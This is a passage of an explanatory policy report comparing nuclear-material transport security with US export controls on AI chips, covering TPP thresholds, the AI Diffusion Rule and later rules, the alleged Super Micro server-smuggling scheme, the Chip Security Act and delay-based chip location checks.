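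These accounts match the older ones on quantity, route and destination, and they appeared within weeks of the shipment. They don't give the number of guards or say when responsibility passed between states, and none mentions a mistake. The operation may have gone perfectly, but the agencies involved wrote most of the accounts. NNSA's 2010 announcement on Chile, as Power Magazine's *Nuclear Security Summit* relayed it, included the earthquake but not the crane or the dockworkers, details that came from a journalist.

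A much larger transfer in May 2026 received less attention. *NNSA completes largest international HALEU shipment* (Salem, 2026) reports that NNSA moved 1.7 tonnes of HALEU from Japan to the United States. The shipment was Category II at most, but if its enrichment was close to 20%, it was larger than the amount that Kemp and colleagues think would be enough for a bomb.

Plans to move Iran's enriched uranium depended on a peace deal when they were reported in June 2026. Kazakhstan had offered to store the uranium at Ulba, the plant from which Project Sapphire removed uranium, according to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*. CBS News' *U.S. military making plans to secure Iran's nuclear materials* (2026) reported that American planners had discussed using US forces to help secure it. Earlier in the year, the IAEA (2026) was pressing Iran to let safeguards resume and to submit a special report on its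 enriched uranium. A shipper would need the information in that report to assign the uranium to a category. Because Iran is outside the Convention, a party to the Convention would also need an assurance before receiving the uranium.

### Thefts during transport

There is no sign that anyone tried to steal the uranium from Kazakhstan or Chile. The main source on thefts is the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, to which 145 states report voluntarily. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) gives a total of 4,626 incidents reported from 1993 to the end of 2025, of which 730 were thefts or attempted thefts. Almost 55% of these, or about 400, happened during authorised transport. The material is still missing in more than 59% of the transport cases, or roughly 240.

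The share of thefts that happened in transit rose to nearly 70% in the past decade. Thieves may be attacking more shipments, but the share would also rise if hospitals and factories got better at protecting what they store. The IAEA estimates that there are 20 million shipments of nuclear and other radioactive material every year. The reported thefts, about 400 in 33 years, average 12 a year, which is a tiny fraction of that traffic even if the true number is several times higher.

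Most of the stolen or missing material is radioactive sources from industrial, medical and analytical equipment. Thieves may think the devices are valuable as scrap or second-hand goods, and some may not know what is inside. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that nearly 4% of thefts had a confirmed link to trafficking. Nuclear material, including ordinary uranium, accounted for 14% of all incidents.

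Because states report voluntarily, the totals are a minimum and the trends are unreliable. Only 34 states reported anything for 2025. The number of incidents rose from 147 the year before to 236, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports. Nuclear Engineering International notes that a jump in 2006 and 2007 came from one state changing its reporting practices. A country with a careful regulator can look worse than one that loses material without noticing. A government that lost weapons-usable material would also have strong reasons not to report the loss, and outside researchers cannot check, because they cannot see the full records.

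The published totals do not separate transport thefts by category, so they provide almost no direct evidence about Category I. The IAEA (2019) reports that the database recorded 12 confirmed trafficking-related incidents with highly enriched uranium and two with plutonium between 1993 and 2018. Most involved grams, and the last seizure of a kilogram or more was in 1994. Time reported in 2010 that employees had stolen the material in every confirmed case of trafficking in highly enriched uranium over the previous 20 years. This suggests that dishonest staff have been a bigger problem than hijackers, though the discovered cases may not be typical.

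For Category I material, an analysis of delay and response times is better evidence than the theft statistics. Industrial gauges are stolen often, but that doesn't show that guarded convoys are easy targets. No convoy robbery is known, but there are too few convoys for that to prove they are safe. Even 1,000 shipments without a theft would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk of up to about 3 in 1,000 per journey. The risk could also rise quickly if a capable group decided to try.

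### Carriers and ports that refuse nuclear cargo

Strict rules also make legitimate shipping harder, because some carriers and ports would rather refuse radioactive cargo than deal with the paperwork. An IAEA working group spent several years on the problem and presented a white paper at a meeting in September 2026, as Hunt (2026) reports in *White Paper aims to facilitate safe and secure transport of radioactive materials*. The white paper attributes refusals and delays to complex rules that differ between countries, but also to public perceptions, lack of awareness, insurance and logistics, so simpler rules would solve only part of the problem. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the meeting that refusals happen even in countries that support the trade.

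Most examples at the meeting concerned medicine and industry, where a late delivery can delay cancer treatment or a safety inspection. But the white paper also lists security risks among the consequences of delay. A shipper with only a few willing carriers may have to use a longer or more predictable route, or store the material along the way, practices that INFCIRC/225 advises against.

Governments can avoid commercial carriers by using specialised ships, as they did for the Chile and Venezuela removals. This is practical for a rare shipment of highly enriched uranium, but not for routine deliveries to hospitals. The white paper proposes eight measures. The meeting also welcomed the revival of national contact points to help resolve refusals, and there were 75 by August 2026. At its final meeting, due in December, the working group is meant to settle how countries will keep dealing with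 refusals after the group disbands.

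## US rules that grade AI chip exports by quantity

The United States has twice written export rules for AI accelerators that, like the nuclear table, set stricter conditions for larger quantities. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The government withdrew a draft of a second set of tiers in March 2026. Narrower rules based on amounts of computing power are in force today. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports of civilian goods with military uses, administers these controls.

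### How total processing performance is calculated

Counting chips would treat an old accelerator and a new one alike, so most of these rules count total processing performance (TPP) instead. TPP is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The main data-centre version of the H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 989 × 16 = 15,824. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each operation counts for half as much, so the score is almost the same. Without this weighting, a manufacturer could double a chip's score by designing it for shorter numbers. If a chip's score varies with the length of the numbers, the highest score counts. The official calculation excludes the higher speed Nvidia advertises for grids of numbers that contain many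 zeros, which the chip can skip.

The main control covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, has a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold. Chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more are also controlled if their performance per square millimetre is high enough. Otherwise, a buyer could get round the first limit by combining several small, dense chips.

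TPP scores can be added together, as can the amounts of plutonium and uranium in a mixed load. A consignment of 100 H100s and 100 A100s has a total TPP of about 2.1 million. But TPP is a theoretical peak that doesn't account for memory, which often limits a chip's actual speed. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but runs many AI models faster because its memory is larger and faster.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

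BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, Taiwan and Britain, faced few restrictions (Tom's Hardware, *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*). BIS would normally refuse a licence for exports to Macau and countries under US arms embargoes, such as China, Russia and Iran. All other countries, including India and Brazil, were in the middle group, and the quantity tiers applied mainly to them.

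| Buyer in the middle group | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recipient | 26.9 million per calendar year | 1,700 | No licence, but no sales through distributors |
| All licensed buyers in one country | 790 million | 50,000 | A licence |
| The same, after commitments between the two governments | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | A licence |
| A "national validated end user" | Set for each company | Up to 320,000 | Security requirements and an arrangement between the two governments |

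The yearly allowance in the first row comes from an official notice to exporters. The notice, *New BIS License Type C75*, describes the allowance as well below the amount needed to train the most advanced models. The country totals come from Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

The allowance covered a whole year, so a buyer could not avoid the limit by splitting an order, as a shipper can under the nuclear table. But 30 front companies could in principle have bought 1,700 H100s each, or 51,000 in total, none of which would have counted against the national limit. The ban on distributors would have made this harder, since an exporter that sells through a middleman may not know who the final buyer is.

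Companies that wanted more chips could apply to become validated end users. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), their chips did not count against the country total either. A company based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could get a "universal" validation covering many countries. It could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied group and no more than 7% in any one country there. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power at home. If it had the equivalent of a million H100s, it could have installed the equivalent of at most 70,000 in Brazil.

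The text that BIS published required every validated company's data centres to have either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. It also banned windows in the server areas. The company had to analyse threats and vulnerabilities, vet its staff, run an insider-threat programme, and have procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. Twice a year it had to report how many chips it had in each facility, including any lost, damaged or resold. Universal users had to tell BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries.

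### What the Diffusion Rule required during shipping

One short paragraph of those requirements, headed "Transit Security", covered the journey. The buyer had to draw up a shipment security plan with the chip supplier, use validated shipping companies, and record who had custody of the chips at each stage. It also had to guard against theft and tampering, inspect and count the chips on arrival, and report any theft, loss or tampering to BIS within 30 days.

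These measures resemble parts of INFCIRC/225, which also calls for a transport security plan and a check of the goods on arrival. But the paragraph did not mention escorts, communications with the police or overnight storage, and it did not require anyone to warn the countries along the route. The thirty-day limit for reporting a theft also meant that stolen chips could be running in another country well before BIS heard about them. A receiver of nuclear material must report a shipment as soon as it is overdue.

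The buyer's status, not the size of the consignment, determined who had to follow the paragraph. A validated company ordering 100 chips needed a shipment security plan, but an ordinary company buying 1,700 under the yearly allowance did not. The validated buyer was also responsible for tracking the chips and keeping them secure in transit. That is reasonable protection against robbery, because the buyer wants its goods. But the buyer may be involved in diversion, so protection against that depended heavily on how well BIS had vetted the buyer.

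The transit paragraph was due to apply from 15 May 2025, eight months before the requirements for data-centre security and staff vetting. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* by the law firm Jenner & Block.

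The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the office also found that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress.

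### The draft of March 2026

In early March 2026, Reuters and Bloomberg reported on draft rules that would have required US permission for AI chip exports almost anywhere, including to allies. Both said the conditions became stricter as the number of chips rose, but they differed on when the receiving country's government would have to get involved.

In the version Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters, even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence. It could be exempt if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that prevented them from being linked into a larger cluster. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need their government to give assurances to the United States. Installations of up to 200,000 could also require visits from American export control officials. For 200,000 or more, officials were considering requiring the foreign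 country to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

Bloomberg's account, as summarized in TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026), also describes a simpler procedure for up to 1,000 chips, with some exemptions. But the host government would be involved only if one company would own more than 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in one country. The government would then have to make both strict security commitments and "matching" investments in the United States, whereas Reuters describes investment and guarantees as alternatives. The draft did not set a ratio for the matching investments.

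The difference between the two reports affects how many governments would have had to give assurances. TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, describes a British company's plan to supply Microsoft with roughly 200,000 accelerators across four sites in the United States and Europe. Even that project would have fallen below Bloomberg's top threshold in any one country. Under Reuters' version, a data centre a fraction of that size could have needed government assurances. The reports may describe different duties, with a written promise at the lower threshold and direct negotiations at the higher one, but this is a guess without the draft itself.

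The effect of a limit also depends on its unit. Bloomberg gives the steps in GB300s, each more than twice as fast as an H100, while Reuters refers simply to chips. As chips get faster, a limit counted in chips allows more computing power, while a limit in TPP allows fewer chips. If a new chip were four times as fast as the H100, the Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance would have covered only 425 of them.

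The Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing new rules but said they would not resemble the Biden administration's. It wanted to formalise the approach of its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had both agreed to invest in the United States. According to the document that Reuters saw, Saudi Arabia had already had to give government assurances in order to buy advanced chips. These differ in purpose from assurances under the Convention, which concern protection during transport. American officials appear to have been mainly concerned with who would use the chips and whether they would stay where they were installed.

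BIS sent the draft to the White House for review on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that an official described the discussions about the draft as preliminary.

### Quantity limits in force in December 2026

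Since 15 January 2026, BIS has reviewed licence applications for some chip exports to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming refusal. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which it can read and write data) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, and AMD's MI325X narrowly does too. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* gives the MI325X's speed as 1,300 trillion operations per second, which at 16 bits is a TPP of 20,800.

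This rule also limits total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The limit rises with American sales, so it protects the American lead in computing power but sets no fixed cap on the amount that China can buy. The exporter must also describe the physical security at the buyer's site and how the buyer will keep out unauthorised remote users. In March 2026 officials were discussing a further limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026).

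A newer rule, in force since 19 November 2026, deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that the exporter knows will supply a "significant" volume of computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing the work among several buildings. Data centres that already supply more than this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule makes an exception for systems that choose products or posts for online shops and social media.

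The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion high. No quantity tier applies there, but companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS warns in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion. This puts pressure on governments without requiring formal commitments, which seem to be left more to separate deals with individual governments. BIS also gave the United Arab Emirates more favourable treatment in a July 2026 rule, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

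### The arguments over quantity tiers

In justifying the rule, the Biden administration's BIS argued that advanced AI models in the wrong hands could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Training such models takes large clusters of chips, so controls based on quantity can focus on the largest buyers without restricting the rest. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes preventing the diversion of chips to China, increasingly through third countries, as another of the rule's aims. A cap on each country's total limits how many chips could be diverted through it, even if its officials are careless or corrupt.

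Chipmakers objected to how widely the tiers applied. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, called the Diffusion Rule "poorly calibrated" in comments to BIS a month before the government dropped the rule (SIA, 2025). BIS had said that the rule would not affect the vast majority of AI technology. The association replied that the rule set country quotas for many mainstream products, regardless of what the buyer wanted them for or how small the cluster was.

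The association represents companies that would have lost sales, but its point about clusters is good. Fifty companies that each bought 1,000 licensed chips could have used up a country's total, though none could have trained a leading model with its share. The next buyer might have been a hospital or a university, which could still have used the yearly allowance. BIS could answer that a smuggler could collect chips from all fifty companies. That is a reason to track the total, but it doesn't show that 50,000 was the right figure for countries as different as India and Iceland.

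Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, told Reuters that the March 2026 draft could help to tackle diversion and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he thought its licence requirements were too broad and worried that the Trump administration meant to use them as leverage in negotiations with allies. The proposed investment condition supports that suspicion, because a foreign government's spending on data centres in Texas does nothing to stop theft or resale in its own country. Inspections and security assurances are easier to defend on security grounds.

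The November 2026 rule avoids some of these problems by basing its requirements on who will use the computing power, so an ordinary buyer in most countries faces no quota. But it depends more on what exporters know about their customers. A data centre's owner can start renting chips to a Chinese company long after delivery. The rule requires a licence for that change too, but enforcing this depends on somebody noticing the change.

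### Permission to export and protection on the way

These tiers determine whether a buyer may have the chips and what it must do in return, whereas a nuclear category determines how strongly to guard a particular load. A 200,000-chip installation would normally arrive in many consignments over several months, and a haulage firm cannot tell from the installation's size whether a lorry with 500 of those chips needs an escort.

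Under the Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance, a company could have received 1,700 H100s in one delivery without a licence. At a rough price of $30,000 per chip, that delivery would be worth about $51 million, yet the rule would not have required a lock, a seal or a tracking device. The seller or its insurer would probably have insisted on some of these to avoid a financial loss, but an insurer has less reason to worry about a buyer who pays in full and then sends the chips on to China.

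The January 2026 rule may even make the journey riskier. A separate alert from Pillsbury (2026) points out that the rule applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made abroad must first go there. A laboratory tests a sample from the batch before the chips go on to China. A chip made in Taiwan therefore crosses the Pacific twice, with extra handovers and time in storage, contrary to INFCIRC/225's advice for nuclear shipments. The test confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the licence allows, but it can't show whether someone removed part of the consignment afterwards.

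The Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 rule both made special provision for chips already in transit, but only so that shipments could legally finish their journey after the rules changed. BIS can add transport conditions to an individual licence, but to grade those conditions consistently it would need thresholds for each consignment as well as for each buyer, data centre or country.

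## The Super Micro smuggling case and the Chip Security Act

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send American AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Two of the men worked for Super Micro Computer, a Californian server manufacturer, and the third was a contractor. An AI server is a data-centre computer that commonly contains eight accelerators. The Southeast Asian company paid for the servers, received them and allegedly sent them on to customers who could not lawfully have them. Prosecutors don't claim that anyone stole servers from a lorry or a warehouse.

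### The alleged route to China

The main source is the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, which summarizes the indictment and states that every fact in it is an allegation. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

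Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang told executives at the Southeast Asian company, called "Company-1" in the indictment, to order servers as if they were for the company's own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Nobody involved had the necessary US licence.

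Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, but the indictment does not give a total value for those that reached China. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025.

As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to remove the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* adds that one company auditor was allegedly off-site during an inspection while the front company paid for his entertainment.

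The conspirators allegedly filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas, or "dummy" servers, for an audit in August 2025. Prosecutors say they used thousands of these during the scheme. They reused some for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, stuck them on the replicas and their boxes, and repacked the replicas in Super Micro's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports from the indictment that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

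A news investigation had already reported the trick in December 2024. It found that smugglers, when warned of an inspection, copied the serial numbers of Super Micro servers already in China and attached them to other machines. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House of Representatives committee quoted the investigation in 2025.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Chang had not appeared in court by then. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and goes on trial in March 2027, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026). Sun's plea supports the outline of the scheme, but no court has tested the allegations against Chang and Liaw.

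Super Micro is not a defendant. In August 2026 it announced that an inquiry led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. Gerut points out that an internal inquiry in 2024 reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion, although the alleged scheme was running at the time.

### Where nuclear transport measures would have helped

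INFCIRC/225 assumes that the receiver wants the material and will raise the alarm if it doesn't arrive. That alarm wouldn't catch the scheme alleged in this case, in which Company-1 wanted the servers to arrive so that it could send them on.

| Alleged step | Nearest nuclear measure | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Company-1 orders servers for hidden buyers | Receiver confirms that it is ready | None, because Company-1 would have confirmed. A visit to its data centres might have exposed the false leases |
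| Super Micro insiders get holds lifted | Regulator authorises each shipment separately | Probably useful, because company insiders cannot lift a government's hold |
| Servers travel to Taiwan and then to Company-1 | Guards, locks and seals | None, because the servers reached the stated customer |
| Company-1 takes delivery | Confirmation of receipt | None, because the confirmation would have been true |
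| A logistics firm repacks the servers for China | Seals and guards | None, unless an outsider kept control of them after delivery |
| Conspirators show replicas to inspectors | None, because transport protection ends at delivery | An inspector would have had to test the servers |

Company-1 could have accepted every box with its seals intact, signed for it and opened it lawfully. A broken seal would have been evidence of wrongdoing only if Company-1 had no right to break it. For example, Super Micro or the US government could have required the seals to stay on until an independent engineer was present to watch the installation.

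Guards would have had to stay with the servers after delivery and report to someone other than the receiver. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a similar method that the chip industry has tried, in which employees watch a production run at the factory, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. The method is expensive and open to abuse, since a bribed escort could make a diversion look legitimate.

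A hidden tracking device would have had a better chance of detecting the diversion as it happened. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities secretly put trackers in shipments they consider likely to be diverted. A tracker in the outer box would have stayed behind when the servers were repacked, but one inside a server could have travelled to China unless the smugglers found it.

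### Checking documents and warehouses

Avellar and Grunewald assess ten ways of verifying compliance with chip export controls, six of which concern the chips' location. They consider only methods that could be in use within about a year.

Document checks trace a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the final site. The checker compares the licence and invoice with the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading (the carrier's record of the goods and the parties) and the warehouse's receiving report. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low, because companies can forge papers or hide behind obscure ownership. They think it would work mainly against smugglers of low or moderate sophistication. In the Super Micro case, many of the shipping records could have been accurate up to the delivery to Company-1.

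They rate on-site inspections as highly effective but expensive. To avoid the alleged deception, inspectors should compare the people they meet with names and credentials sent in advance, check the stickers for tampering, and test whether the equipment works. The strongest test is to switch on a chip and have it prove its identity using a cryptographic key stored inside it, because copying a sticker does not copy the key. Inspectors also need to know which chips should be there, but current US rules do not generally require buyers to keep inventory logs.

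Inspectors could also order the return of particular chips. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy or consulate. Staff there would test them and send them back. The short deadline makes it difficult to bring a chip back from another country in time. If a fraction *f* of a large stock is missing and BIS requests *n* chips at random, the chance of choosing at least one missing chip is:

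1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips were missing, 59 requests would give a 95% chance of detecting at least one missing chip. If almost all the servers in a warehouse were replicas, one or two requests would usually be enough to detect one.

BIS has few staff for such work, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest it could accredit private auditors. The allegation about a "friendly" auditor is a reason for BIS to assign the auditors itself. If the exporter chooses the auditor, a salesperson who wants the next order may influence who inspects the customer.

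### How many chips smugglers have moved

Prosecutors have brought other smuggling cases besides the Super Micro case. In October 2026 they charged the owner of a California technology company with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

The dollar value of a smuggling case gives only a rough idea of how many chips were involved. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. That is about $37,500 per chip. At the same price, Company-1's $2.5 billion would have bought about 67,000 chips.

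Nobody knows the total, and researchers have estimated it in different units and for different periods.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Estimate cited by CSET | 2024 and 2025 | Over 450,000 chips | Not given |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million (90% confidence) |

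CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, based its estimate on public reports, using a probabilistic model to account for doubts about their accuracy. One source was online advertisements for smuggled chips. Sellers who stated their stock in advertisements for servers claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per advertisement, which implied that around 100,000 H100s were on offer. CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable, since a seller can advertise chips that don't exist.

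*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, starts with indictments and investigative journalism that point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. That is about a quarter of the computing power China acquired lawfully or made itself, which would therefore be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding the group's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled brings the total to about 1.86 million, and smuggled chips would make up a little over a third of it.

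The figure of over 450,000 chips comes from *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It would match Epoch AI's median if the average smuggled chip had about one and a half times the capacity of an H100. That is plausible, because newer chips such as Nvidia's B200 are considerably faster.

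The range is wide because detected cases set only a minimum. Jacob Feldgoise, the CSET researcher whom Tavenner interviewed, says it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of smuggling remains hidden. Known cases of 300,000 H100-equivalents would imply a total of 600,000 if 50% is hidden and 3 million if 90% is. The 3 million figure is far above the top of Epoch AI's range.

Trade statistics provide a partly independent check on the estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference of more than $3 billion. But countries' trade records also disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of counting goods that pass through a third country, so the gap supports the estimates but does not confirm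 them.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill required mechanisms "that implement location verification" on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a broader version in March 2026.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version, which defines a "chip security mechanism" as a security mechanism based on software, firmware (software built into a device) or hardware, or "a physical security mechanism". The definition includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved destination. Commerce would decide which mechanism to require, and one would be enough, so an exporter might be able to comply without any new technology in the chip.

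The mechanism would have to make it possible, "to the maximum extent practicable", to verify reliably whether someone had illegally diverted the chip. This qualification is similar to the one in the Convention, but here a single government department would decide what is practicable. Rehman compares the committee's deadlines with those in the original bill.

| Requirement | May 2025 bill | March 2026 version |
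|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Exporters must report when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of completing the assessment |

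If the bill became law in December 2026, exporters might not need the first mechanisms until December 2027, or the stronger ones until about December 2030. These are the latest dates, so Commerce could act sooner.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. The alleged use of the same replicas for two inspections supports this criticism, because smugglers who know the date have time to prepare. The bill would also allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Without such a record, an inspector would have trouble knowing what should be in a warehouse.

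Industry has objected mainly to the technology. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and a cosponsor, replied that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing and that the company did not respond to questions.

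Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone would be weak evidence. But Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a basic prototype of a location check for the H100, and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own. The objection that location checks are infeasible therefore looks weak. Doubts about how well they would withstand a skilled smuggler are more reasonable. The association's objection also matters less if Commerce accepts audits instead.

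The Act was not yet law at the start of December 2026. It was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Negotiators were expected to release the final text that month. Foster plans stricter legislation in 2027, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and could not connect to other chips until somebody had verified it.

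### How delay-based location checks work

A delay-based check measures how quickly a chip answers a message. It relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light, and works as follows:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret cryptographic key in each chip.
2. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip an unpredictable message.
3. The chip uses its key to produce a reply that only it could have produced.
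4. The landmark checks the reply and records how long the round trip took.
5. The time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

The calculation is:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in ordinary optical fibre. If a landmark in Singapore receives a reply after 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. To allow for faster connections, a cautious regulator could use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. The 6-millisecond reply would then place the chip within 900 km of Singapore, still well short of Shenzhen.

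Congestion or an indirect route makes the reply slower, so the chip appears farther away than it is. A slow reply means the check has failed to place the chip near the landmark, but it doesn't prove that the chip is in China. Using several landmarks can narrow down its position. The method is harder to apply near a border, because a chip in northern Vietnam and one in southern China could both be within range of a landmark in Hanoi.

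*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, considers this method much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could add delay to hide a chip's location, or use private high-speed lines to make the chip seem closer than it is. The private lines are a risk mainly if the regulator assumes ordinary internet speeds. An attacker who took control of a landmark could also falsify the measured times.

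Delay-based location checks cost little compared with the value of the chips. Avellar and Grunewald give estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. CSET compared the checks with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than the checks did. But Feldgoise told Tavenner that delay-based checks have serious limitations and that inspections are useful for following up suspicious results.

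### The gap during shipping and storage

A chip can respond to a landmark only when it has power and a network connection, and it has neither while it is in a crate on a ship or in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald therefore conclude that delay-based checks reveal little between export and installation and could not detect a diversion in transit. The alleged Super Micro scheme took place largely within this period. Company-1's servers could have gone from the delivery bay to China without anyone switching them on.

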